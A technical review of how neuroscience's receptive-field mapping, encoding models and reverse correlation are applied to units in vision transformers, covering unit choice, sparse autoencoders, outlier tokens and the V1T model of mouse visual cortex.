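# Receptive-field and encoding-model methods for probing units in vision transformers

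## What is being borrowed from neuroscience, and the two settings in which it is used

A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of an image in which changes alter the neuron's response, together with the weight that each location carries. An encoding model predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to a given image. Neuroscientists have long described single cells in these two ways, and researchers now use both to describe units in vision transformers, which are neural networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. A unit is one number inside the network, or at its output, that varies from image to image.

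A transformer is in many ways easier to study than an animal. A unit gives the same response every time the model gets the same image, and an experimenter can test as many images as the computer allows. But physiologists developed these methods on cells that respond to a small part of the visual field, and a transformer's design does not restrict its units to a small part of the image.

### The receptive field

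According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington defined a "receptive field" as the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex. Hartline then applied the term to the eye, where it meant the area of retina that light must reach for a particular ganglion cell, one of the retina's output cells, to fire.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, applied Hartline's concept to the brain. They recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light at one place after another. They mapped each place where a spot changed a cell's firing and noted whether the firing increased or decreased.

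Such a map records the outline of the receptive field and the sign of the response at each point, meaning whether light there raises or lowers the cell's firing. In one of their cells, light lowered the firing within a vertical strip 1° wide and 4° long (the full moon covers about half a degree), and the cell produced a burst of impulses when the light went off. Light on either side of the strip raised the firing. A spot 5° across, large enough to cover the whole field, had no effect because the two kinds of region cancelled each other.

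The layout of excitatory and inhibitory regions in a cell's field explains its responses to other shapes as well as spots, including its preference for an orientation. Another cell had an excitatory centre with inhibitory flanks. It responded weakly to a 1° spot and strongly to a vertical slit of light measuring 1° by 8°. A horizontal slit produced no response, even though it crossed the same excitatory centre. Hubel and Wiesel explained this as simple addition of excitation and inhibition. The vertical slit collects excitation along the full length of the central strip, while the horizontal one covers a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks.

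The procedure had limits that matter for anyone who copies it. Some cells barely reacted to small spots, so Hubel and Wiesel had to vary the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until the cells responded. Others responded only to movement. The outer borders of a field were often vague, and Hubel and Wiesel warned that its measured size may depend on the size and brightness of the spot and on the background light. A measured receptive field therefore depends on the probe as well as the cell. The procedure was also slow, taking two to nine hours for each of the 45 cells they studied thoroughly.

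### The encoding model

A map of signed regions becomes an encoding model once someone puts numbers on it. In the simplest version, the predicted response is

$$\hat{r} = f\Big(\sum_x w(x)\, I(x)\Big)$$

where $I(x)$ is the brightness of the image at location $x$, and $w(x)$ is the weight of that location, positive in excitatory regions and negative in inhibitory ones. The function $f$ is a simple nonlinearity, for example one that sets negative sums to zero, since a cell cannot fire fewer than zero impulses. With the weights in hand, anyone can compute a prediction for any image, including images that the cell has never met. That makes the description something that can fail.

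Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, made this a standard for the whole field, arguing that neuroscientists can claim to know what the visual system does once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural scenes. They thought models built on linear receptive fields could meet this standard in the early visual system, but only with added nonlinear mechanisms that adjust a cell's responsiveness according to the context and history of the stimulus. The formula above has no such mechanism, so it is only a starting point.

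A model meant to predict responses to arbitrary stimuli has to be tested on stimuli it was not fitted to. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes how to do this in brain imaging. An experimenter extracts features from each stimulus, fits a regression from the features to the recorded activity, and scores the predictions on responses to stimuli not used in the fitting. The last step matters because a model with many features can overfit, which means it matches accidents of the training data, so it looks accurate on that data but predicts new data poorly. The choice of features is the scientific hypothesis. If a set of features predicts held-out activity in some part of the brain, some of the information in those features is probably present there.

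The same discipline applies to a transformer. "This unit responds to vertical edges in the upper left of the image" is a small encoding model expressed in words. A researcher who has looked only at the images that suggested this description hasn't tested it.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

Transformers began as networks for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the architecture to images with as few changes as possible.

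The first step cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each patch of a colour image holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map $\mathbf{E}$ turns these into a vector of fixed length $D$, and this vector is the patch's token. ($D$ is 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, and 1,280 in ViT-Huge, the largest.)

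The network then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image. The network also adds a position embedding to every token, which is a learned vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The original model numbers these places from first to last, and before training the embeddings contain no information about two-dimensional layout. In the 224-pixel example, with 14 patches to a row, the network has to learn from data that patch 15 is directly below patch 1.

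The tokens now pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. With $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$ for all the tokens as they enter block $\ell$, each block computes

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard range. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Learned linear maps compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The network compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key. Each block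 of ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own learned maps, and merges the results.

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector (to 3,072 numbers in ViT-Base), applies a nonlinearity, and shrinks it back to length $D$.

Both equations end by adding the block's own input, so attention and MLP layers add to a token's vector rather than replacing it. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream, and it is one place where researchers look for units. After the last block, the class token's vector is normalised once more and passed to a classifier as the network's summary of the image.

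### Why the transfer is not automatic

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, each layer takes input only from a small neighbourhood of the layer below. After $L$ layers of $k \times k$ filters, moved one pixel at a time, a unit's input comes from a square $1 + L(k-1)$ pixels wide, or 7 pixels for three layers of 3 × 3 filters. Changes outside that square cannot affect the unit, so the experimenter knows the outer limit of its receptive field before measuring anything. Anatomy gave Hubel and Wiesel a similar but much looser limit. Every cell they recorded had its receptive field entirely within the half of the visual field opposite the cell's side of the brain.

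Before a vision transformer's first attention layer, each value in a patch token depends only on its own patch, so its receptive field ends at the patch's border. Attention weights are all greater than zero, so from the first block onward a change in any patch can alter any token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that only the MLP layers are local, while self-attention is global. The theoretical receptive field of nearly every unit is therefore the whole image.

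That statement is true but almost useless, because a unit may take practically all of its input from its own patch, with a trace from everywhere else, or it may pool the entire image evenly. The architecture permits both, so we can only find out which a unit does by measuring it.

The idea of a fixed map is also hard to apply because the network computes its attention weights from the image, so the places that feed a token can change from one image to the next. A single set of weights $w(x)$ is then an average over the images used in the experiment. A patch token has a nominal location in the image, but after several blocks much of the information it carries may have come from elsewhere, and the class token has no location at all. The choice of which number to call a unit also needs justification, since a transformer has no obvious equivalent of a single cell.

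### Probing the network, or probing a stand-in for a neuron

Researchers use these methods on vision transformers for two quite different purposes.

One use of these methods is to understand the transformer itself. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether orientation tuning of the kind found in V1 arises at all in a network that mixes information globally from its first layer. They used networks that other groups had already trained on images, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP method, which learns to match images with their captions. Leaving the weights unchanged, they showed each network striped patterns at 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths, and recorded activations at nine depths. They recorded no animal neurons, so the results describe only the network. The measurements also contain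 no noise, so if a description of a unit is wrong, the error comes from the description or the choice of test images.

The other purpose is to understand neurons. Researchers fit a model to recordings from an animal, so that each output of the model predicts one recorded cell, and then experiment on the outputs as if they were the cells. Neuroscientists call this an in silico experiment. It removes the limit that held Hubel and Wiesel to 45 cells, because researchers can test a fitted model on any number of stimuli long after the recording has ended. However, a receptive field measured on an output is a property of the model, and is evidence about the neuron only to the extent that the model predicts that neuron correctly. A model fitted to photographs may predict responses poorly for the noise or stripes used in probing.

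An image-trained transformer such as DINOv2 can be the object of study in one paper and supply features for a model of the brain in another. *V1T* (Li, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task-driven models of the brain from data-driven ones. In a task-driven model, a network first learns an ordinary vision task such as object recognition, and the experimenter then fits only a mapping from its features to the neurons. In a data-driven model, the whole network learns from the neural recordings. The outputs of both kinds of model represent neurons, whereas a transformer studied in its own right has no such outputs, so readers need to check which number the researcher probed and what it is supposed to represent.

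### V1T: a transformer fitted to mouse visual cortex

V1T, a data-driven model, is a convenient example of the second use because its design is fairly simple. The main recordings come from the 2022 Sensorium competition, a contest to predict the responses of mouse V1. Each of five mice stood on a treadmill with its head fixed, facing a monitor 15 cm from its left eye. A two-photon microscope recorded calcium signals, an indirect measure of firing, from 7,334 to 8,372 neurons per mouse.

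The monitor showed greyscale photographs for half a second each, with a short blank between them. For every neuron and every presentation, the experimenters accumulated the activity from 50 to 500 milliseconds after the image appeared into one number, which the model has to predict. Each mouse saw about 5,000 different images once, with 90% used for training and 10% for validation (choosing the model's settings). The test set is a further 100 images, shown ten times each and mixed in among the rest. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from trial to trial, and the repeats make it possible to distinguish this variation from the model's errors. Li and colleagues also fitted the model to a second dataset, with colour images and ten other mice, but only about 1,000 neurons per mouse.

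The model has two parts. The core is a small vision transformer shared by all the mice. It takes the photograph, reduced to 36 × 64 pixels, and cuts it into patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Unlike the patches of the original vision transformer, these overlap heavily because the window moves one pixel at a time, which produces a 29 × 57 grid of 1,653 tokens. The grid is dense because the neurons' receptive fields are spread over a large part of the monitor, and with only a few tokens, many neurons would have to share the same position. The tokens, each a vector of 155 numbers, go through four blocks of attention and MLP. V1T also feeds running speed and pupil measurements into these blocks.

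The second part is the readout, which differs for each mouse and turns the core's features into one predicted response per neuron. V1T uses a Gaussian readout, a design from earlier convolutional models. For each neuron $i$ it learns a position $\mu_i$ on the token grid, as the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian whose spread expresses how uncertain that position still is and shrinks as training goes on. The prediction uses only the feature vector $\mathbf{z}(\mu_i)$ at that position:

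$$o_i = \mathrm{ELU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}(\mu_i) + b_i\big) + 1$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the neuron's 155 feature weights and $b_i$ is a constant. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0, so adding 1 keeps the predicted response positive. A readout with a separate weight for every feature at every token would need 256,215 weights per neuron instead of 155. This readout also uses each cell's position in the cortex to help find $\mu_i$, since neighbouring cells in V1 tend to respond to neighbouring parts of the scene.

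Li and colleagues trained the core and the readouts together from scratch to minimise the Poisson loss, which sums $o - r\log o$ over neurons and trials, where $r$ is the recorded response and $o$ is the prediction. For a given $r$, this term is smallest when $o$ equals $r$. They summed the training signal from all the mice before each update, so that the core had to learn features useful for every animal.

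The readout position $\mu_i$ determines where the model picks up features for a neuron, but it doesn't determine which pixels those features depend on. Li and colleagues describe $\mu_i$ as the centre of the neuron's receptive field. That is a safe reading in a convolutional core, because the features at a grid position come from nearby pixels. In V1T, however, four layers of attention can bring information from anywhere in the photograph to the token at $\mu_i$, so finding the relevant pixels requires mapping the model's output.

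## Choosing what counts as a unit

An experimenter first has to decide which number to map. This is easy in V1T because each output is trained to predict the response of one recorded neuron. A transformer trained only on images has no outputs matched to neurons. After every block of ViT-Base, the residual stream holds 768 numbers at each of 197 tokens, or 151,296 per image, and the MLP inside each block computes four times as many. Some of these numbers make poor units because their tuning depends on the arbitrary way the network stores its vectors.

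### Rotating the residual stream

One channel of the residual stream at one token, such as the 300th number in the vector for the top-left patch, is an obvious but problematic choice of unit, because the network could store the same vectors along different axes and behave identically.

Take a residual stream with only two channels, $\mathbf{h} = (a, b)$. The first channel, $a$, is 1 when the patch contains a vertical edge and 0 otherwise. The second, $b$, is 1 when the patch is red. A later layer reads off the edge with the weights $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)^\top$, which gives $\mathbf{h}\mathbf{w} = a$. Now rotate the stream by 45°:

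$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{h}Q = \Big(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)$$

and replace the later layer's weights by $Q^\top\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)^\top$. The later layer then computes

$$(\mathbf{h}Q)(Q^\top\mathbf{w}) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{b-a}{2} = a$$

This is the same number it received before, for every possible image, but the two channels now respond differently. Someone recording them would find that the first responds to both vertical edges and red, and that the second goes up for red and down for vertical edges. Before the rotation, the same person would have reported one detector for vertical edges and one for red. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either report.

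A privileged basis is a set of axes that the computation itself singles out. In principle the residual stream has none, because rotating it leaves the model's output unchanged if the weights are rotated to compensate. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works through this algebra for the query, key and value maps of a transformer and confirms numerically that the compensated rotation changes nothing beyond rounding error. *ARO* (2026) points out that every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, in every layer, must absorb the same rotation, because all of them share one running sum.

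A rotation preserves a vector's length, so normalisation that only rescales length does not tie a network to particular axes. But the layer normalisation in a standard vision transformer also multiplies each channel by its own learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts such gains among the things that do. It also notes that trained networks develop preferred axes anyway. Earlier work attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that treats the existing axes as special because it scales the update to each weight separately.

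A residual channel may therefore be meaningful, but its tuning needs to be checked. Channel 300 in one network may also play a different role from channel 300 in another network trained from a different initialization. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proposes freezing the early layers as a low-compute way to give separately trained networks the same axes, and tests this on a vision transformer among other models.

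### MLP neurons and attention heads

Inside the MLP, by contrast, the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero (the GELU in vision transformers is a smoother version of this) turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If the vector is first rotated with the same $Q$, it becomes $(0, -\sqrt{2})$, which the nonlinearity turns into $(0, 0)$, and no later weights can recover the signal. A rotation at this point therefore changes what the network computes, so the axes are privileged.

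For this reason, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the word "neuron" only for values that come out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and describes them as more likely to mean something individually. Mohan and colleagues tested orientation tuning in residual channels, MLP neurons and other units, and relied on the fixed axes to follow the same MLP neuron across training checkpoints.

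In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) started from an image of random noise and changed it step by step to increase one unit's activation, summed over all patches. For MLP neurons after the GELU, this produced recognisable textures, parts and objects. For individual entries of the queries, keys and values, it produced fine, meaningless patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to crowding, because the queries, keys and values have only 768 entries each to hold their features, while the MLP has 3,072 neurons. But the queries, keys and values also lack a privileged basis, which could produce the same result. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the MLP layer is wider and also has a privileged basis.

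An attention head's output is another candidate. At each token, a head in ViT-Base produces a vector of 64 numbers, the weighted average of the value vectors. Multiplying the head's value map by any invertible matrix, and the map that follows by the inverse, leaves what the head adds to the residual stream unchanged. The 64 channels are therefore arbitrary, but the head as a whole is not, because it has its own attention weights. It makes much more sense to measure the length of the vector a head adds to a token, or where the head attends, than to plot a tuning curve for one of its channels.

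The outputs of a readout don't have this problem, because rotating V1T's core features and adjusting the readout weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Even a unit on a privileged axis can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning features overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once, but it means that each neuron takes part in representing many features.

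A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that an experimenter fits afterwards to the activations of a trained model. In the version that Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, fitted to every layer of three vision transformers, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

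Here $\mathbf{x}$ is one token's vector from the residual stream. The encoder scores a large number of features, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each entry $z_i$ of the resulting vector is a unit. The decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up $k$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimize the error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ over many tokens. Because each token can use so few features, the error is lowest when the features are directions that recur across images.

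*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used 7,680 features for models with 768 channels, allowed 38 to be active at a time, and fitted them on all the patch tokens of about 1.28 million images. These settings have no agreed values. Kim and colleagues tried a range and kept autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

Autoencoder features have an advantage over residual channels when the residual stream is rotated, because applying the same rotation to the autoencoder's weights preserves every feature's activations exactly. But the features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network. Changing the dictionary size may split one feature in two, and anything in the variance the autoencoder doesn't explain has no corresponding unit.

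Kim and colleagues tested whether features are easier to understand than raw neurons. They mixed pictures of what activates features with pictures of what activates raw neurons, 640 per layer, and asked people to rate whether each had an understandable meaning, without telling them which was which. Both the researchers and 16 outsiders rated the features clearly higher at every layer. But not all features are easy to understand. Colin and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps, and asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for an ordinary supervised ViT-B and 71 for DINOv2. Scores were higher for models whose features respond in compact regions.

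Kim and colleagues also describe vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, citing earlier work. The behavioural evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it. People were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80% for the transformer ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues repeated the test after replacing the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably because people could still rule out the wrong image by elimination. The transformer's original score is about 27 points above its baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50, which reverses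 the ranking. Transformer neurons may still be more polysemantic, but this test doesn't support that claim, and it measures how well people understand a unit rather than how many unrelated things the unit responds to.

### What averaging over tokens costs

The same channel, neuron or feature exists at every patch token, and a common way to get one response per image is to average:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} r_p$$

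Mohan and colleagues do this for all their units. This is reasonable for a striped pattern that fills much of the image, because the aim is to find the unit's preferred orientation, not its preferred location.

Averaging a unit's responses over all tokens removes the location information needed to map a receptive field. Suppose a unit responds with 1 at the token whose patch contains a vertical edge and 0 at the other 195. The average is 1/196 whether the edge is in the top left or the bottom right. Mapping this average with a small moving stimulus will produce a field that covers the whole image, although the response at each token depends on a single patch. The average also can't distinguish a strong response at one place from a faint one everywhere.

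Averaging activations over tokens can hide some units entirely. Kim and colleagues found position detectors, features whose activation depends on a token's position. In early layers many respond at a particular row, column or patch, and in later layers their patterns are more diffuse. Since such a feature is active at much the same tokens whatever the image shows, its average should barely change from image to image, and anyone working with averages would mistake it for a dead unit.

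Keeping the values separate takes little extra work. Ghiasi and colleagues show a fifth-layer feature that is most strongly activated by an image of a lizard on a gravel road. A grid of its activations shows high values on the gravel and low values on the lizard. Averaging them would have shown only that the image contained something the feature responds to.

### Does a deep token still represent its own patch?

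That grid is informative only if each patch's token still represents that patch. This isn't guaranteed after several layers of attention, and researchers have tested it in ways that don't all measure the same thing.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared each token in the final block with the image patches at every position. Their measure is high when images with similar pixels in a patch also have similar vectors at the token. Tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patch best, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The residual stream helps explain this, because in the second half of the network the vector that a patch token carries forward is large compared with what each layer adds to it. Localisation was much weaker in a model trained to classify from the average of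 all tokens instead of from the class token.

Ghiasi and colleagues agree with Raghu and colleagues about every layer except the last. They applied the classifier that ViT-B/16 normally uses on the class token, unchanged, to one final-layer patch token at a time. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, against 84.20% with the class token, so almost any final token holds enough information to identify the object. Raghu and colleagues had found that individual patch tokens classify poorly in the upper layers, but they used a different model, ViT-B/32, and classifiers fitted on ten images per class. The two results about localisation are compatible in any case, because a token can resemble its own patch more than any other and still carry a summary of the whole image.

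Later work has not settled on what counts as a unit. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) alters some of a vision transformer's tokens and reconstructs the image from the result. The damage appears only in those tokens' patches. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) compares image tokens from the same region with tokens from other regions, layer by layer. The spatial structure is clearest around layers 7 to 9, and by layer 23 all regions look nearly alike.

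Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, explain part of the disagreement by measuring two things separately. The first is whether a linear model can recover a patch's colours and textures from its token, scored on images not used to fit the model. The second is whether tokens from a crop of an image match tokens from the corresponding region of the full image. They trained networks of four sizes with DINO, a method that learns without labels by making different crops of an image produce matching outputs. They then trained each size again with an added task called iBOT, in which the network predicts a teacher network's output for hidden patches. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both use this task.

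In the two smaller sizes, colour and texture remained about as recoverable as before, but matching got much worse, falling by about 17 percentage points to 24.8% in the last block of ViT-B. In the two larger sizes, matching improved by 3 to 4 points, while all six measures of colour and texture fell in the last block. A deep token can lose information about its patch's appearance while keeping information about its position, or the reverse, depending on the network's size and training.

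### Outlier tokens and registers

Some tokens retain almost no information about their patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers emerge around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background.

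Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to test what information the outliers contain. The predicted patch position was exactly right 41.7% of the time from a normal token and 22.8% from an outlier. Pixel reconstruction was also less accurate from outliers. However, a classifier given a single token identified the type of aircraft in 79.1% of photographs when that token was an outlier, compared with 17.1% when it was normal. They concluded that large networks identify patches that carry little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens.

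In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. When they copied the highest activation of these "register neurons" to a token of their choice and set it to zero at all other tokens, the outlier moved to the chosen token. They could also move it out of the image tokens and into an extra token added to the trained model, without retraining. Switching the neurons off entirely reduced the model's object-recognition accuracy by about 20%, so the network depends on them.

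When MLP neurons are the units, standard probing can therefore miss their function. For a register neuron, it would probably yield a description such as "responds to uniform background". That description might even predict the neuron's activity on new images without revealing that the neuron determines where the network stores its global information.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, where the position probe scored 45.5% on normal tokens and 7.6% on outliers, but found that not all of the original claims held for other models. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest DINOv2 sizes, whereas Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models of other families, including OpenCLIP-B. In Swin and PVT, transformers that process the image at several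 resolutions, information was split differently between outliers and normal tokens. Swin's outliers, for example, reconstructed pixels slightly better than its normal tokens did.

Their probe found the right position for only 6.8% of normal tokens in OpenCLIP-B, although it had fewer positions to choose from than in DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit DINOv2's advantage to iBOT, which they believe makes tokens retain local information. But the models they compared differ in training data and much else. Weng and colleagues changed only the iBOT task and found that it weakened one kind of local information at every size. They didn't measure position directly, so iBOT may still help tokens retain position.

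Outlier tokens particularly affect two of the candidate units. A channel at a fixed token can encode its patch in one image and the whole scene in another, depending on whether the patch is plain. Probe images with a small stimulus on a blank background contain many plain patches. In an average over tokens, 2% of tokens with ten times the usual norm contribute about a sixth of the total norm. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to identify the features that carry this global information in CLIP. A simpler precaution is to record each token's norm and exclude the outliers, or to use a model trained with registers.

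Registers don't solve every problem with patch tokens. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that during long training of its model, which has registers, patch tokens gradually became more similar to the class token, even though the lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable. Checking for outliers would not reveal this drift, so the experimenter has to test directly, in the layer and model being studied, whether a token still depends on its own patch.

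| Unit | What it assumes | Measurements that remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream channel at one token | The channel's axis means something, and the token still represents its patch | Receptive field and tuning of that channel in that one network, with outlier tokens set aside |
| Channel averaged over patch tokens | The axis means something, and location doesn't matter | Tuning to properties such as orientation or colour; no receptive field |
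| MLP neuron after its nonlinearity, at one token | The neuron has one main meaning, and its job is to detect something in the image | Receptive field and tuning, and changes in both during training |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature at one token | The fitted dictionary matches the directions that the network uses | Receptive field and tuning, reported with the dictionary's size and its unexplained variance |
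| Attention head's output | The head acts as a whole | Length of the vector it adds, and where its attention falls; no tuning of single channels |
| Readout output | The model predicts the recorded neuron correctly | Receptive field and tuning of the model's output, as predictions about the neuron |

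## Mapping a receptive field with noise images

After choosing a unit, the experimenter looks for the pixels it depends on. Hubel and Wiesel mapped the receptive fields of neurons by shining a spot of light at one place after another. Reverse correlation, a later method from physiology, uses random images instead. The experimenter records the unit's response to many random images, then averages the images, giving more weight to those that drew a stronger response. A pixel that raises the response tends to be brighter than usual in the heavily weighted images, so it appears bright in the average. A pixel that lowers the response appears dark, and one with no effect appears grey.

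Li and colleagues used this method on the outputs of V1T. It works just as well on a unit inside an image-trained transformer, as long as the experimenter hasn't lost the unit's location by averaging its activations across token positions.

### The procedure

1. Generate $N$ noise images of $d$ pixels. Draw every pixel independently from the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. Count brightness from middle grey, so that the mean is zero and dark pixels are negative.
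2. Run the network on each image $\mathbf{x}_n$ and record the unit's response $r_n$.
3. Subtract the mean response $\bar{r}$ from every response.
4. Average the images with these centred responses as weights:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(r_n - \bar{r})\,\mathbf{x}_n$$

The result has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. Physiologists call their version the spike-triggered average, because they average the stimuli that came just before each spike. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) divides by the number of spikes instead of $N$, which only changes the scale. Dividing by the total response would be a bad idea for a transformer unit, because its responses can be negative and sum to nearly zero.

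One set of noise images can map every unit at once. Chichilnisky counts this as an advantage when recording from many neurons, because the stimulus doesn't have to be centred on each cell in turn. In V1T, a single run through the noise images is enough to map all the outputs for a mouse.

### What the average estimates

For Gaussian noise there is an exact answer. Take one pixel, with value $x$, and hold the others fixed. The Gaussian density $\varphi(x)$ has slope $\varphi'(x) = -x\,\varphi(x)/\sigma^2$, so $x\,\varphi(x)$ can be replaced by $-\sigma^2\varphi'(x)$. Integrating by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the response:

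$$\int x\, r(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2\int r(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\int r'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

The boundary term vanishes because the density falls towards zero much faster than any ordinary response grows. Averaging over the other pixels as well gives Stein's lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i\, r(\mathbf{x})] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The left side is the quantity the procedure estimates at pixel $i$. The right side is the average, over noise images, of the unit's gradient at that pixel, which is how much the response changes per small change in brightness. Reverse correlation therefore measures a mean gradient without computing any gradients, which is why it can be used on animals.

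Suppose the unit is a filter followed by a nonlinearity, $r = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, like the simple encoding model of a V1 cell. Its gradient is $f'(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$, so the map is $\mathbf{w}$ multiplied by a constant. The shape of $f$ affects only the constant. Chichilnisky proves this without calculus. Every noise image has a mirror image on the other side of $\mathbf{w}$ that produces the same response. If both are equally likely, their components perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ cancel. The argument needs noise in which all images of the same length (the square root of the summed squares of their pixels) are equally likely, as they are when the pixels are independent Gaussians.

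Once the experimenter has the filter, finding $f$ takes little extra work. The experimenter groups the noise images by the value of $\hat{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and plots the mean response of each group. Chichilnisky did this for ganglion cells from monkey retinas, then used the model to predict their responses to new noise. For one cell, the model's typical error was 0.384 spikes per time bin, nearly as low as the 0.382 from predicting with the average of nine earlier repeats of the same stimulus. He expected the model to do less well deeper in the visual system. A transformer has no trial-to-trial noise, so any scatter around the curve beyond the error in the estimated filter comes from something that a single filter can't describe.

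We have no reason to think a unit several blocks deep has a single filter. Stein's lemma still applies, because it assumes only that the response is reasonably smooth, but the map is an average of gradients that may differ between noise images.

### Uniform noise

Li and colleagues didn't use Gaussian noise. They drew each pixel from a uniform distribution, in which every brightness between two limits is equally likely. For pixels between $-c$ and $c$, the same integration by parts gives

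$$\mathbb{E}[x_i\, r(\mathbf{x})] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c^2 - x_i^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

This is still an average gradient, but it gives the most weight to images in which pixel $i$ is near middle grey and none to images in which that pixel is fully black or white. The weighting can distort the map of a nonlinear unit, but it doesn't affect the map of a linear one, whose gradient is the same for every image.

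Suppose a unit receives two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and responds with $e^{3x_1 + x_2}$. Gaussian noise would recover the 3:1 ratio of the weights. With uniform noise, each map value relative to the mean response is $\coth w_i - 1/w_i$, which gives 0.67 and 0.31, a ratio of only 2.1. More images won't correct this error. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) shows the same kind of error in a simulated neuron with a sigmoid nonlinearity. Under uniform noise, the average leaned towards the corner of the stimulus space, where the pixels have equal weight.

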